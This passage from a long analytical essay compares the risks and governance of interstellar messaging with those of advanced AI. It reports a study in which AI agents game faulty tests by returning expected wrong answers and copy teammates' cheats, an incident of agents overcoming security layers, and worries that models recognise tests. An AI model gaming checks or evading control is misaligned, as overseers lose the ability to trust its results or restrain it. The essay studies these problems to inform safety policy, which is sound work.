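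(1 − q) × k / (k + 1).

If q is one half, this is 49.5%, and making small failures ten times as common raises it only to 49.95%. A long record of incidents therefore protects well against disasters that resemble those incidents, but not at all against others. A warning also doesn't help if people ignore it, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

Nobody knows the value of q for AI, and this is the main point of disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares think the failures that matter most are of the new kind. Their opponents can reply that capabilities improve by degrees, so people will probably see clumsy attempts to escape human control before a skilful one. The July incident is some evidence for the opponents, because people stopped the agents even after they had overcome several layers of security. It would be stronger evidence if the company had acted on the signs it saw in May.

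Fast feedback makes AI safer than METI when it comes to harms that existing systems can cause. A company that sells a chatbot learns about most of its faults and can repair them, while a METI sender learns nothing. This advantage shrinks as systems approach the point at which they could resist correction. Much like a METI sender, the developer of the first superintelligence would have to get a single act right and would discover the result only later. The developer could still draw on experience with weaker systems, whereas METI has no weaker version of contact to learn from.

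### Time to prepare

The delay that prevents METI senders from learning also gives everyone else time. Even if somebody on GJ 273b answers the message as soon as it arrives, humanity has until 2042 to decide who should reply and what to say. Astronomers can use that time to search the planet's atmosphere for gases that living things produce.

Cooper proposed on Centauri Dreams that METI groups wait to transmit until humanity knows something about whom it is addressing. Telescopes and tiny probes would spend the rest of the century examining nearby planets. He was willing to bet that by 2100 astronomers would find any life that exists within 50 light years, and he asked whether there was any reason to send messages now instead of in 100 years. One reader welcomed the idea but doubted that humanity had the patience for it. Another pointed out that scientists need results before their next grant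 application and politicians before their next election. Six American presidential elections fall between the sending of the GJ 273b message and the earliest reply, so each government could easily leave the matter to its successor.

AI leaves institutions far less time. Open Forum's *Running amok* reports that the research group METR found the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four months. At that rate, the tasks would have become almost 70% longer in the three months it took news of the Medicare breach to reach the prime minister's office. Australia hopes to introduce its AI safety law in 2027. If the law took effect at the end of that year, 18 months after the breach, agents would at the same rate be completing tasks about 23 times as long as when it happened.

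The trend may not continue, and danger does not rise in proportion to how long a system can work. But legislators who write rules for the agents of 2026 will probably be regulating something quite different by the time the rules apply. When OpenAI published its reporting framework in September, it said that developers had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed the agency about a month after recording the breach. A duty to report incidents within days would have removed most of that delay, but it would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI found the breach, and a parliament would still need months to act on such a report.

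## Whether evidence can settle the size of the risk

Waiting helps people judge a danger only if they can gather evidence about it in the meantime. At the 2015 press conference on active SETI, Brin called it "the only really important scientific field without any subject matter", The Space Review reported. Nobody has observed an alien civilization, so nobody can count how many are hostile. AI developers can at least run experiments on the systems they build, so they might be able to meet a demand to show that their work is safe before they proceed, while the same demand could stop METI for good.

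### Haqq-Misra's argument

The astrobiologist Jacob Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, argued that research cannot settle whether METI is dangerous. He asks whether contact would do humanity more good than harm, and calls this the METI risk problem. He writes the value of sending a message as

U = pM − C,

where p is the probability that aliens detect us, M is the average value to us of their response, and C is the cost of transmitting. M could be a very large gain or a very large loss, and we can't tell which.

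Haqq-Misra claims to prove that this question is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it before someone discovers aliens. If so, a moratorium on messaging until we know more would last until SETI succeeds, which may never happen.

His proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of finding a single method that can tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Many cases are easy. A program that prints one word stops, and a program that keeps adding one to a number doesn't. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method works for every case. Suppose a program H could always tell. A programmer could then write a program D that reads another program's code, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own code, and does the opposite. Given its own code, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction,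 so H cannot exist.

Haqq-Misra imagines a machine that takes in all our evidence about aliens and either concludes that contact would be beneficial, concludes that it would be harmful, or remains undecided. A second machine stops only if the first reaches either conclusion. Asking whether the evidence settles the question is then the same as asking whether the second machine stops. He infers that the METI risk problem is as unsolvable as the halting problem.

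### Where the proof fails

Haqq-Misra shows that a person who could solve the halting problem could also solve the METI risk problem. This means the METI problem is no harder than the halting problem, but it doesn't prove that the METI problem is undecidable. To prove that, he would have to show the reverse, that a solution to the METI problem would let us solve the halting problem.

Easy questions also reduce to the halting problem. For example, to find out whether 91 has a divisor other than 1 and itself, we could write a program that tries every number from 2 to 90, stops if one divides 91 exactly, and otherwise runs forever. A solution to the halting problem would tell us whether the program stops, but we already know it does, because 91 is 7 × 13. Haqq-Misra's proof doesn't depend on anything about aliens, so if it worked, it would also show that no evidence could settle whether a drug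 cures headaches.

Undecidability applies only to infinite families of questions. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer. We may not know which one does, but that is ordinary ignorance, which evidence can reduce.

A theorem of this kind does apply to AI. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether its output has some property of interest, such as never including a forbidden command. So nobody can build a perfect safety checker for all software. Engineers can still prove that particular programs are correct and test the ones they can't prove anything about.

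### What evidence could say about a message

Haqq-Misra presents his proof as a formal version of a 2012 argument by Alan Penny, and says readers who find the conclusion obvious can skip the proof. Penny argued that the outcome of METI could be anything from very good to catastrophic, and that we can't narrow the range until we detect an extraterrestrial civilization. His argument is a claim about what evidence exists, and it's more convincing than the proof.

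The claim is still too strong, because people can act on probabilities and some evidence bears on p. Suppose astronomers study a target planet and lower their estimate of the chance that anyone lives there from 1% to 0.01%. The expected harm from its inhabitants and the expected benefit both fall by a factor of 100, so the message becomes safer but also less worth sending. Astronomers can learn from such research how much is at stake in a given message, but not whether M is positive or negative.

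Even discovering a civilization might not reveal whether M is positive or negative. A signal would show that somebody exists, and perhaps that they want to talk, but not how they treat weaker neighbours. We would learn even less from it about anyone else who might overhear our reply. Haqq-Misra accepts that people would still have to debate whether to lift a moratorium after a discovery.

His argument also applies to only one reason for a moratorium. The critics who signed the 2015 statement wanted worldwide discussion and agreement, and people can discuss a risk and vote on it without learning anything new about aliens.

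### Three policies for acting without knowing

Haqq-Misra thinks research can't help, so he describes three assumptions a policy could start from. Under "precautionary malevolence", people assume that M is negative and send nothing until SETI succeeds. Some supporters would wait even longer, until humanity is morally mature. Haqq-Misra objects that this could take thousands of years, and asks why anyone would search for aliens in the meantime with no plan to answer them. One reason to search is that people could learn from a signal without replying.

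Under "assumed benevolence", people assume that M is positive. They should then transmit if the expected benefit exceeds the cost, though they may do better to wait, because new telescopes will identify better targets and make METI cheaper.

Haqq-Misra proposes "preliminary neutrality", which sets M at zero. A message is then worth −C, so governments have little reason to pay for one. Private sponsors may still spend their own money. SETI and METI would both continue until one succeeds, and all transmissions would then stop for a global discussion.

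Setting M to zero is less neutral than it looks. A person who knows nothing about aliens might think a great benefit and extinction equally likely. With the values in Jones's simple model, extinction loses more than twice what a tenfold rise in consumption gains, so equal odds of the two would make M negative. Haqq-Misra also defends neutrality by arguing that contact is unlikely, but that is a claim about p, and a low p makes METI matter less without making M zero.

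### What silence from the stars can show

Haqq-Misra counts the lack of replies to earlier messages as evidence for neutrality. This is very weak evidence, because the best-known messages have not yet reached their targets.

SETI's failure to find a signal is more informative, but mainly about how common loud civilizations are. If astronomers had checked 30,000 randomly chosen stars and found nothing, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 stars were then sending the kind of signal they looked for. That sample size is in line with Vakoch's estimate of SETI's coverage. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so this limit would still allow for 10 million senders.

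Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 argued from models of how fast a civilization could cross the galaxy that we must be alone, since we see no trace of anyone. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) similarly calculate in *The Search for Technosignatures* that a civilization travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since Earth formed. But they reject Hart and Tipler's conclusion because scientists have barely searched for such traces. They also cite a study which found that artefacts more than about 4 million years old would probably not survive for us to find. If 4,500 visits were spread evenly, they would come a million years apart, and only about four would fall within the last 4 million years.

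All of this evidence concerns whether anyone is there, so silence can lower p but reveals almost nothing about M.

Silence may also be evidence about the risks of technology. Charbonneau describes the theory of a "great filter", a barrier that prevents life from developing into a civilization that others can detect. We may have been lucky enough to pass this barrier already, or it may lie ahead, in which case most civilizations may destroy themselves, perhaps with AI. Silence is consistent with both possibilities, so it can't show how dangerous AI is. AI also explains silence less well than nuclear war does, because a superintelligence that had replaced its makers might be at least as easy to detect as they were.

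### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Researchers can measure some of the dangers of AI. One fear is that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons, which would greatly increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested part of this concern.

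In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, during 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that represent the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to have the internet but no AI. The assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

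Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, though chance could explain even that gap. A larger share of the AI group also got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

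The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. It's weaker evidence that the models gave no dangerous help, because so few people in either group succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. A terrorist group might also include someone with training, or have more than eight weeks.

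The result also goes out of date quickly. The participants used models that are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. By October 2026 Amodei was writing that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much AI helps people with such work. His comment, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026), gives no figures. A new trial could check whether the answer has changed, but it would have to be published faster than this one, which came out six months after its last session.

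### How cheating spreads among AI agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a mild form of misalignment by giving AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code tailored to them, and to report any task they couldn't complete properly. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent gets a passing score without doing the work.

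Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and recorded the predictions in advance. Each agent was one session of a model, and about 80% used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Others worked in teams, where they could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. In another experiment, each agent belonged to a network of 256 and could see the work of six neighbours. What an agent saw made a large difference:

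| What changed | Share cheating without it | Share cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| The record showed a teammate's accepted cheat | 4% | 94% |
| At least one neighbour in the network cheated | 2% | 44% |
| The agent had seen an accepted cheat on an earlier problem | 32% | 70% |
| The record said an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Honest agents in the network posted warnings | 30% | 12% |

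An AI reviewer checked the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats still cheated themselves. They may have learned a working method from the record, regardless of how it was labeled.

Vaid could look for causes by changing one detail and running the same model again. In one comparison, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading a sentence stating that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked in teams with an empty record and did not see that sentence, 4 cheated. METI researchers cannot run this kind of test, because they have no way to compare how aliens respond to different versions of a message.

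Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. The spread of cheating may also depend on the setting, since none of 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on the second problem they received.

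Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task involved programming. Cheating on a faulty test is also very different from resisting human control. Even so, a developer whose safety tests ran this model only on its own would have correctly measured a cheating rate of 7% and had no idea that the rate could exceed 90% in a team.

### Low risk for an unreassuring reason

Companies have to combine many such results into a judgment about the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It also lists ways the company could be mistaken. For example, models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow.

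Three members of METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had probably been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

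The last criticism is the most serious, because a test is informative only if a dangerous system would probably fail it. Suppose that a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, that safe systems always pass, and that a dangerous one fails with probability s. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous becomes

0.1(1 − s) / [0.1(1 − s) + 0.9].

If s is 99%, the chance falls from 10% to about 0.1%. If s is 50%, it falls only to 5.3%, and if s is 10%, only to 9.1%. The reviewers who doubt Anthropic's methods are doubting that s is high. If s is low, passing many tests would provide little reassurance if the tests all had the same weakness.

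In its March 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about alignment tests, which it thought might be weaker because models can notice they are being tested. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) says it's hard to tell whether training has made models safer or taught them to game the benchmarks. She calls the science of loss of control "nascent" and finds it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

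A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, so limited capability is a sound reason for judging the July models low-risk. But this reason gets weaker as models become more capable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report for METR that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If testers can't tell how capable a system is, they can't safely assume it is too weak to do harm.

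Reviewers also depend on what a company shows them. The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

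Some of the reassurance comes from releasing the models. In March, METR said it would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is real evidence, but nobody had it when Anthropic decided to release the model.

### Estimates from experts

When tests can't settle a question, people often turn to experts' estimates. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. The individual figures they cite vary widely and refer to different events:

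| Source of the estimate | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at leading AI conferences (2023) | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms humans at every task | 38% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Bengio (2023) | AI turns out to be catastrophic | 20% |
| Amodei | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization | 10–25% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | Near certainty |

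The other 62% of the researchers surveyed presumably gave less than 10%, so the estimates run from small probabilities to near certainty. Some of this spread comes from differences in what the estimates cover. A civilization-wide catastrophe need not kill everyone, and only some estimates assume that developers succeed in building very powerful AI. Two of the figures date from 2023, before most of the evidence about today's agents existed. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt the development of superintelligence, so they have a reason to emphasise high figures.

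These numbers are also much less reliable than a weather forecaster's probabilities, which anyone can check against hundreds of days of weather. Before the biology trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of participants with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks. Both figures were much too high, and the forecasters could learn this within months. A person who gives a 10% chance of extinction will never get such a correction, because survival is consistent with the estimate and extinction would leave nobody to check it. The errors in the trial don't show that experts overestimate the risk of extinction.

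The estimates don't settle whether AI's benefits justify the danger. In Jones's fuller model, with relative risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% if AI only speeds up growth and 29% if it also halves the death rate. Amodei's whole range lies between those limits, so two people could accept his figures and reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much AI will reduce mortality.

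The estimates are more useful for deciding whether to take precautions. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear and other industries adopt strict safeguards against dangers hundreds of times less likely than 10%, with far fewer lives at stake. Someone who thinks the true figure is 1% should still want serious precautions. Disagreement over the figure matters more for measures with large downsides, such as a decades-long halt.

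### Whether the fears are projections

Charbonneau argues that fears of aliens are projections of human history. Her evidence comes from SETI's beginnings in the Cold War. At the 1971 conference, the astronomer James Elliot suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union signal aliens by exploding their combined nuclear arsenals at once, far from Earth. Researchers who feared nuclear war wondered whether alien civilizations had destroyed themselves. Now that people worry about the environment, astronomers plan to look for industrial pollution on distant planets. If she is right, and fears of machines are also projections, there is reason to distrust all estimates of either risk.

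Her criticism applies to hopes as well. Drake expected aliens to send us libraries of knowledge and start a new Renaissance, an idea that comes from European history just as the comparison with Columbus does. Anyone who dismisses the fear of METI as projection should therefore dismiss much of the case for it too.

The origin of a fear doesn't show that it is unfounded. People in the 1960s feared nuclear war because they remembered Hiroshima, but the missiles were real. Charbonneau accepts that people often have good reason to be anxious about new technology. But if people would fear aliens whether or not aliens were dangerous, their fear is no evidence of danger, and we have to look for other evidence.

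Researchers can run experiments on AI whose results don't depend on how anyone feels about machines, but there is almost no comparable evidence about aliens. Human behaviour is also a better guide to AI than to aliens, because today's models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Vaid used research on human conformity to predict that AI agents would copy a cheat more readily if the system had accepted it, and they did. But many also copied rejected cheats, and did so more readily than the theory suggests. Researchers can therefore test predictions about AI that are based on human behaviour, while the comparison with Columbus can't be tested until somebody makes contact with aliens.

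### What it would take to show that either is safe

AI researchers can also check their tests by deliberately training a model to misbehave and seeing whether testers who don't know about it find the problem. Repeating this with many models would give an estimate of s, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour researchers think of. Anthropic's risk report already cites the company's experience with adversarially designed training as part of its case.

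If testers caught nearly all the planted faults, and their predictions about each new model kept being right, scientists could have good grounds for the broad consensus on safety that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for. They are far from that point today, and they may never reach it if a superintelligence behaves in ways that researchers can't observe in weaker systems. But it gives researchers a goal, and money and time could improve their chances of reaching it.

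METI has no comparable research programme. Nobody can plant a hostile civilization to test whether astronomers would recognise it, and after a century of better telescopes they may still know nothing about anyone's intentions. Critics who demand proof of safety before a transmission are therefore asking for a ban with no foreseeable end. They may be right to want one, since the world loses little by staying quiet, but they should defend it as a ban. Alternatively, they could ask for something achievable, such as a vote on whether to accept a risk that nobody can measure.

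Because AI companies can collect evidence about the risk, they are also responsible for doing so. Nobody can blame a METI group for skipping a test that doesn't exist, but a company is at fault if it tests its agents only alone when it could have tested them in teams. A company that profits from passing a test also has a reason to choose an easy one, so its own claim that a system is safe should count for much less than the same finding from reviewers who can choose the tests, see the failures and publish without its permission.

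## Which kinds of restraint work in both cases

Outside reviewers can restrain an AI company only if it has to give them access, and a vote can restrain a METI group only if the group has to respect the result. The five main proposals for making such restraints binding are professional norms, consultation before acting, a conditional moratorium, control of equipment, and laws on licensing and liability, but few of them suit both activities.

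### Professional norms

A norm with no legal force can work if everyone able to act belongs to the same profession, accepts the rule and would lose standing by breaking it. Interstellar messaging has never met these conditions. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995) proposed that governments consult each other in the United Nations committee on outer space and that the General Assembly consider making the decision. Under the draft, the public would see any message before it was sent, and no state should transmit before the consultations or cooperate with senders who ignored the principles.

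Bilder wrote in 2020 that researchers and institutions still had no opportunity to endorse the draft. The METI critics who replied to Johnson on Centauri Dreams explained that the attempt at consensus had "foundered on a basic disagreement", the same one that divides people over METI today.

The International Academy of Astronautics has had more success with rules about what to do after detecting a signal. Under its *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, ratified in June 2026, nobody should reply to a confirmed signal until consultations through the United Nations and similar bodies have finished. But a footnote excludes METI as a "separate and distinct subject", so a group that has detected nothing can transmit without breaking the academy's rules. The academy also left the procedure for replies to a separate agreement, as it had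 in 1989, and that agreement still doesn't exist.

The new rules also have no signatories. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) explains that the drafting group wanted the whole SETI community to share responsibility for them. About 15% of the committee's members commented on an early draft. The group later invited more than 350 people to comment and received 30 responses, most of them favourable. A press release from the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) describes more than 350 researchers as involved, which seems to include many who never answered. Professional scientists may follow such rules anyway, but a snack company or an artist with access to a transmitter has little reason to.

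The nearest equivalent in AI is the voluntary safety framework, where a company states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. Only a few companies build frontier systems, and they watch each other closely, which should help a norm spread. But each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it when compliance becomes expensive.

The frameworks have still been useful because they give outsiders something to check. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have also begun to build on them by enacting laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so the largest developers no longer follow the frameworks only by choice.

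### Consultation before acting

Consultation needs a body that can speak for the people at risk and has time for the question, and actors who are willing to wait for its answer. The International Academy of Astronautics' *A Decision Process for Examining the Possibility of Sending Communications* proposed that an international body "broadly representative of Humankind" decide whether to send messages. In September 1996 the academy sent the proposal to the 63 countries on the UN space committee. It also admitted that UN bodies would probably give the subject little attention before anyone detected a signal, and that only a member government could put it on the agenda.

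The academy was right about the lack of attention. It presented its proposal to the committee in 2000, and the UN "noted the report and filed it", according to the critics on Centauri Dreams.

Governments already pay attention to AI. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

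The compact is only a proposal so far. The G20 is a promising place to negotiate it because both the United States and China are members, though most countries have no seat of their own. Burnham did not ask companies to stop until governments agree, so they could train several new generations of models during the talks. He has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so slow negotiations could delay that law. With METI, a few years of talks would do almost no harm, but few governments want to hold them.

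### Bilder's case for non-binding measures

Bilder saw no immediate need for a treaty on SETI and METI. He preferred non-binding measures, known as soft law, such as a UN General Assembly resolution that would endorse the existing protocols, establish monitoring and give countries a basis for their own laws. Governments agree to such measures more readily than to treaties because they carry less risk.

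He argued that contact is a remote prospect, that the subject mainly concerns a few countries and scientists, and that responsible professionals will probably follow the protocols anyway. He also feared that many governments would have little interest in a treaty, and that a treaty few of them ratified could weaken its own principles.

Bilder's trust in professionals is questionable even for METI, because the rules most researchers accept cover detections and replies, and some senders aren't SETI researchers. His reasons are weaker still for AI. There are few frontier developers, which makes a treaty easier to negotiate but not unnecessary, since their work could affect everyone. The risk isn't remote if estimates like Amodei's 10–25% are anywhere near right. Professional responsibility may not be enough either, because Bilder expected that "strong governmental or other pressures" might lead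 people to ignore the protocols in special situations, and frontier developers face such pressures all the time.

His worry about a poorly supported treaty does apply to AI. If the United States and China stayed out, a treaty would mostly bind countries that aren't building frontier systems.

Soft law could also be a first step. The academy's proposal notes that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 grew out of a non-binding declaration that the UN adopted in 1963. A similar four-year process would be quick enough for METI but very slow for AI.

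### A moratorium that somebody can lift

A conditional moratorium has to state what would end it and who decides. METI's critics have trouble with the first. One reader of Centauri Dreams accepted waiting a century but complained that the critics always find a new reason to wait longer, and asked them for "exit points". Under the academy's 1995 draft, the General Assembly might lift a halt by voting to send a message, but the vote could settle only whether people accept the risk, not how large it is.

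Scher and colleagues have drafted an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can proceed safely, which they think could take decades. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models. The ban would start at about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would make a system dangerous.

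The council governing the agreement would begin with the United States and China and could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. The two countries have most of the power needed to enforce a halt, but only about a fifth of the world's people. If they alone decided when to resume, everyone else would again face a risk that others had accepted for them. A larger council would have a better claim to represent humanity but might act too slowly when the technology changed.

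The council would also need to judge safety claims from developers based in its member countries. Each government might want to end the halt early if it expected its companies to win, or keep it in place if it expected them to lose. Independent testers could limit this bias by publishing their results.

Wide participation matters much more for AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a halt by both countries without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. They acknowledge that governments lack the political will for the agreement they propose, and that it would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. A METI moratorium would have much smaller drawbacks, but a single sender could break it in an afternoon.

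### Control of equipment

Governments could restrain METI by controlling large transmitters. States that refused to cooperate with unapproved senders, as the 1995 draft proposes, could close their own dishes to them. Countries already license radio transmitters, and they could also require operators to record where each powerful beam points and to announce any message in advance. These rules would cost little and would not interfere with asteroid radar.

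Restrictions on transmitting would work only if most countries with suitable equipment adopted them. METI International is based in San Francisco but sent its message to GJ 273b from Norway, so an American rule about transmitters might not have stopped it. A sender could also use a laser, which needs no radio licence. Control would be most effective against powerful beacons, because few organisations could afford to build one and it would be hard to hide.

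For AI, the equipment to control is computer chips. Scher and colleagues think controlling them is practical because advanced chips are expensive, a few companies make most of them, and frontier training needs thousands. Their proposed agreement would ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The smallest of the five frontier developers identified by Epoch AI had about 37,500 times as much capacity, so the limit could still work if better training methods greatly reduced the number of chips needed. It would also bring inspectors into many universities and small companies that have no plans to build superintelligence.

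Authorities would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers, but keeping track of them could be difficult. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about allegations that a customer had diverted Nvidia's chips to China. Huang said he had been unaware of this (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

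A record of where a dish points would reveal most attempts at METI. It is harder to tell whether a chip is being used to serve customers or to train a new model, so Scher and colleagues would give inspectors physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitors.

### Licensing

A licensing system requires an applicant to satisfy an authority before acting. For METI, the authority could check a signal's strength and direction and whether the public had been told, but not whether the message was safe. It could sensibly allow faint signals and refuse powerful ones.

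An AI regulator can test the product itself. As of December 4, 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals for such testing, and none had become law. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status | Who tests the models | Distinctive feature |
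|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revision of a bill introduced in July | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, limits on the growth of capabilities, and liability |

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among its cosponsors. That version would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision drops that aim, and Obernolte has not formally backed it. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) shows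 that the July version would have licensed the organisations that check AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring approval for the models themselves.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on November 19. They released the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Maloy is a Republican, which makes SAFE the only one of the three bills with support from both parties.

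SAFE comes closest to addressing the fear of superintelligence. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release. A federal AI centre could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately.

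All three proposals will have difficulty becoming law. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse and need a member to reintroduce it.

The Trump administration already reviews frontier models before release under a framework it calls voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions amount to a licensing system, although a June executive order explicitly states that it does not create one. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the standards were opaque and the oversight unpredictable (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A licensing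 law would at least let companies and the public know which standard a model had to meet.

### Why liability reaches only some harms

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes another House draft, from October, that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. These measures could encourage companies to prevent incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the victim could identify the developer and the developer could pay damages.

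A lawsuit over METI would rarely meet these conditions. Harm from the Arecibo message could not reach Earth for about 50,000 years, long after its senders and their institutions had disappeared. Even if aliens responded sooner, the victims would have to prove that a particular message, rather than decades of television and radar, had attracted the aliens. Most senders could also pay very little.

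AI companies are much richer, but liability adds no further financial pressure once the damages exceed what a company can pay. At Jones's figure of $10 million per life, a company worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, would run out of money after

$1,750,000,000,000 / $10,000,000 = 175,000 deaths.

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of killing 100 million people. The expected harm is 1 million deaths, or $10 trillion. The company's expected payment is at most 1% of $1.75 trillion, or $17.5 billion, which is less than 0.2% of the expected harm. If the system killed everyone, the company would pay nothing because nobody would be alive to sue it.

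As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Developers would then pay for some of the catastrophic risk before a catastrophe, when victims could still collect. This could work for AI, because weaker systems already cause accidents, but not for METI, because nobody would know that a message had nearly caused a disaster.

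### Johnson's special class

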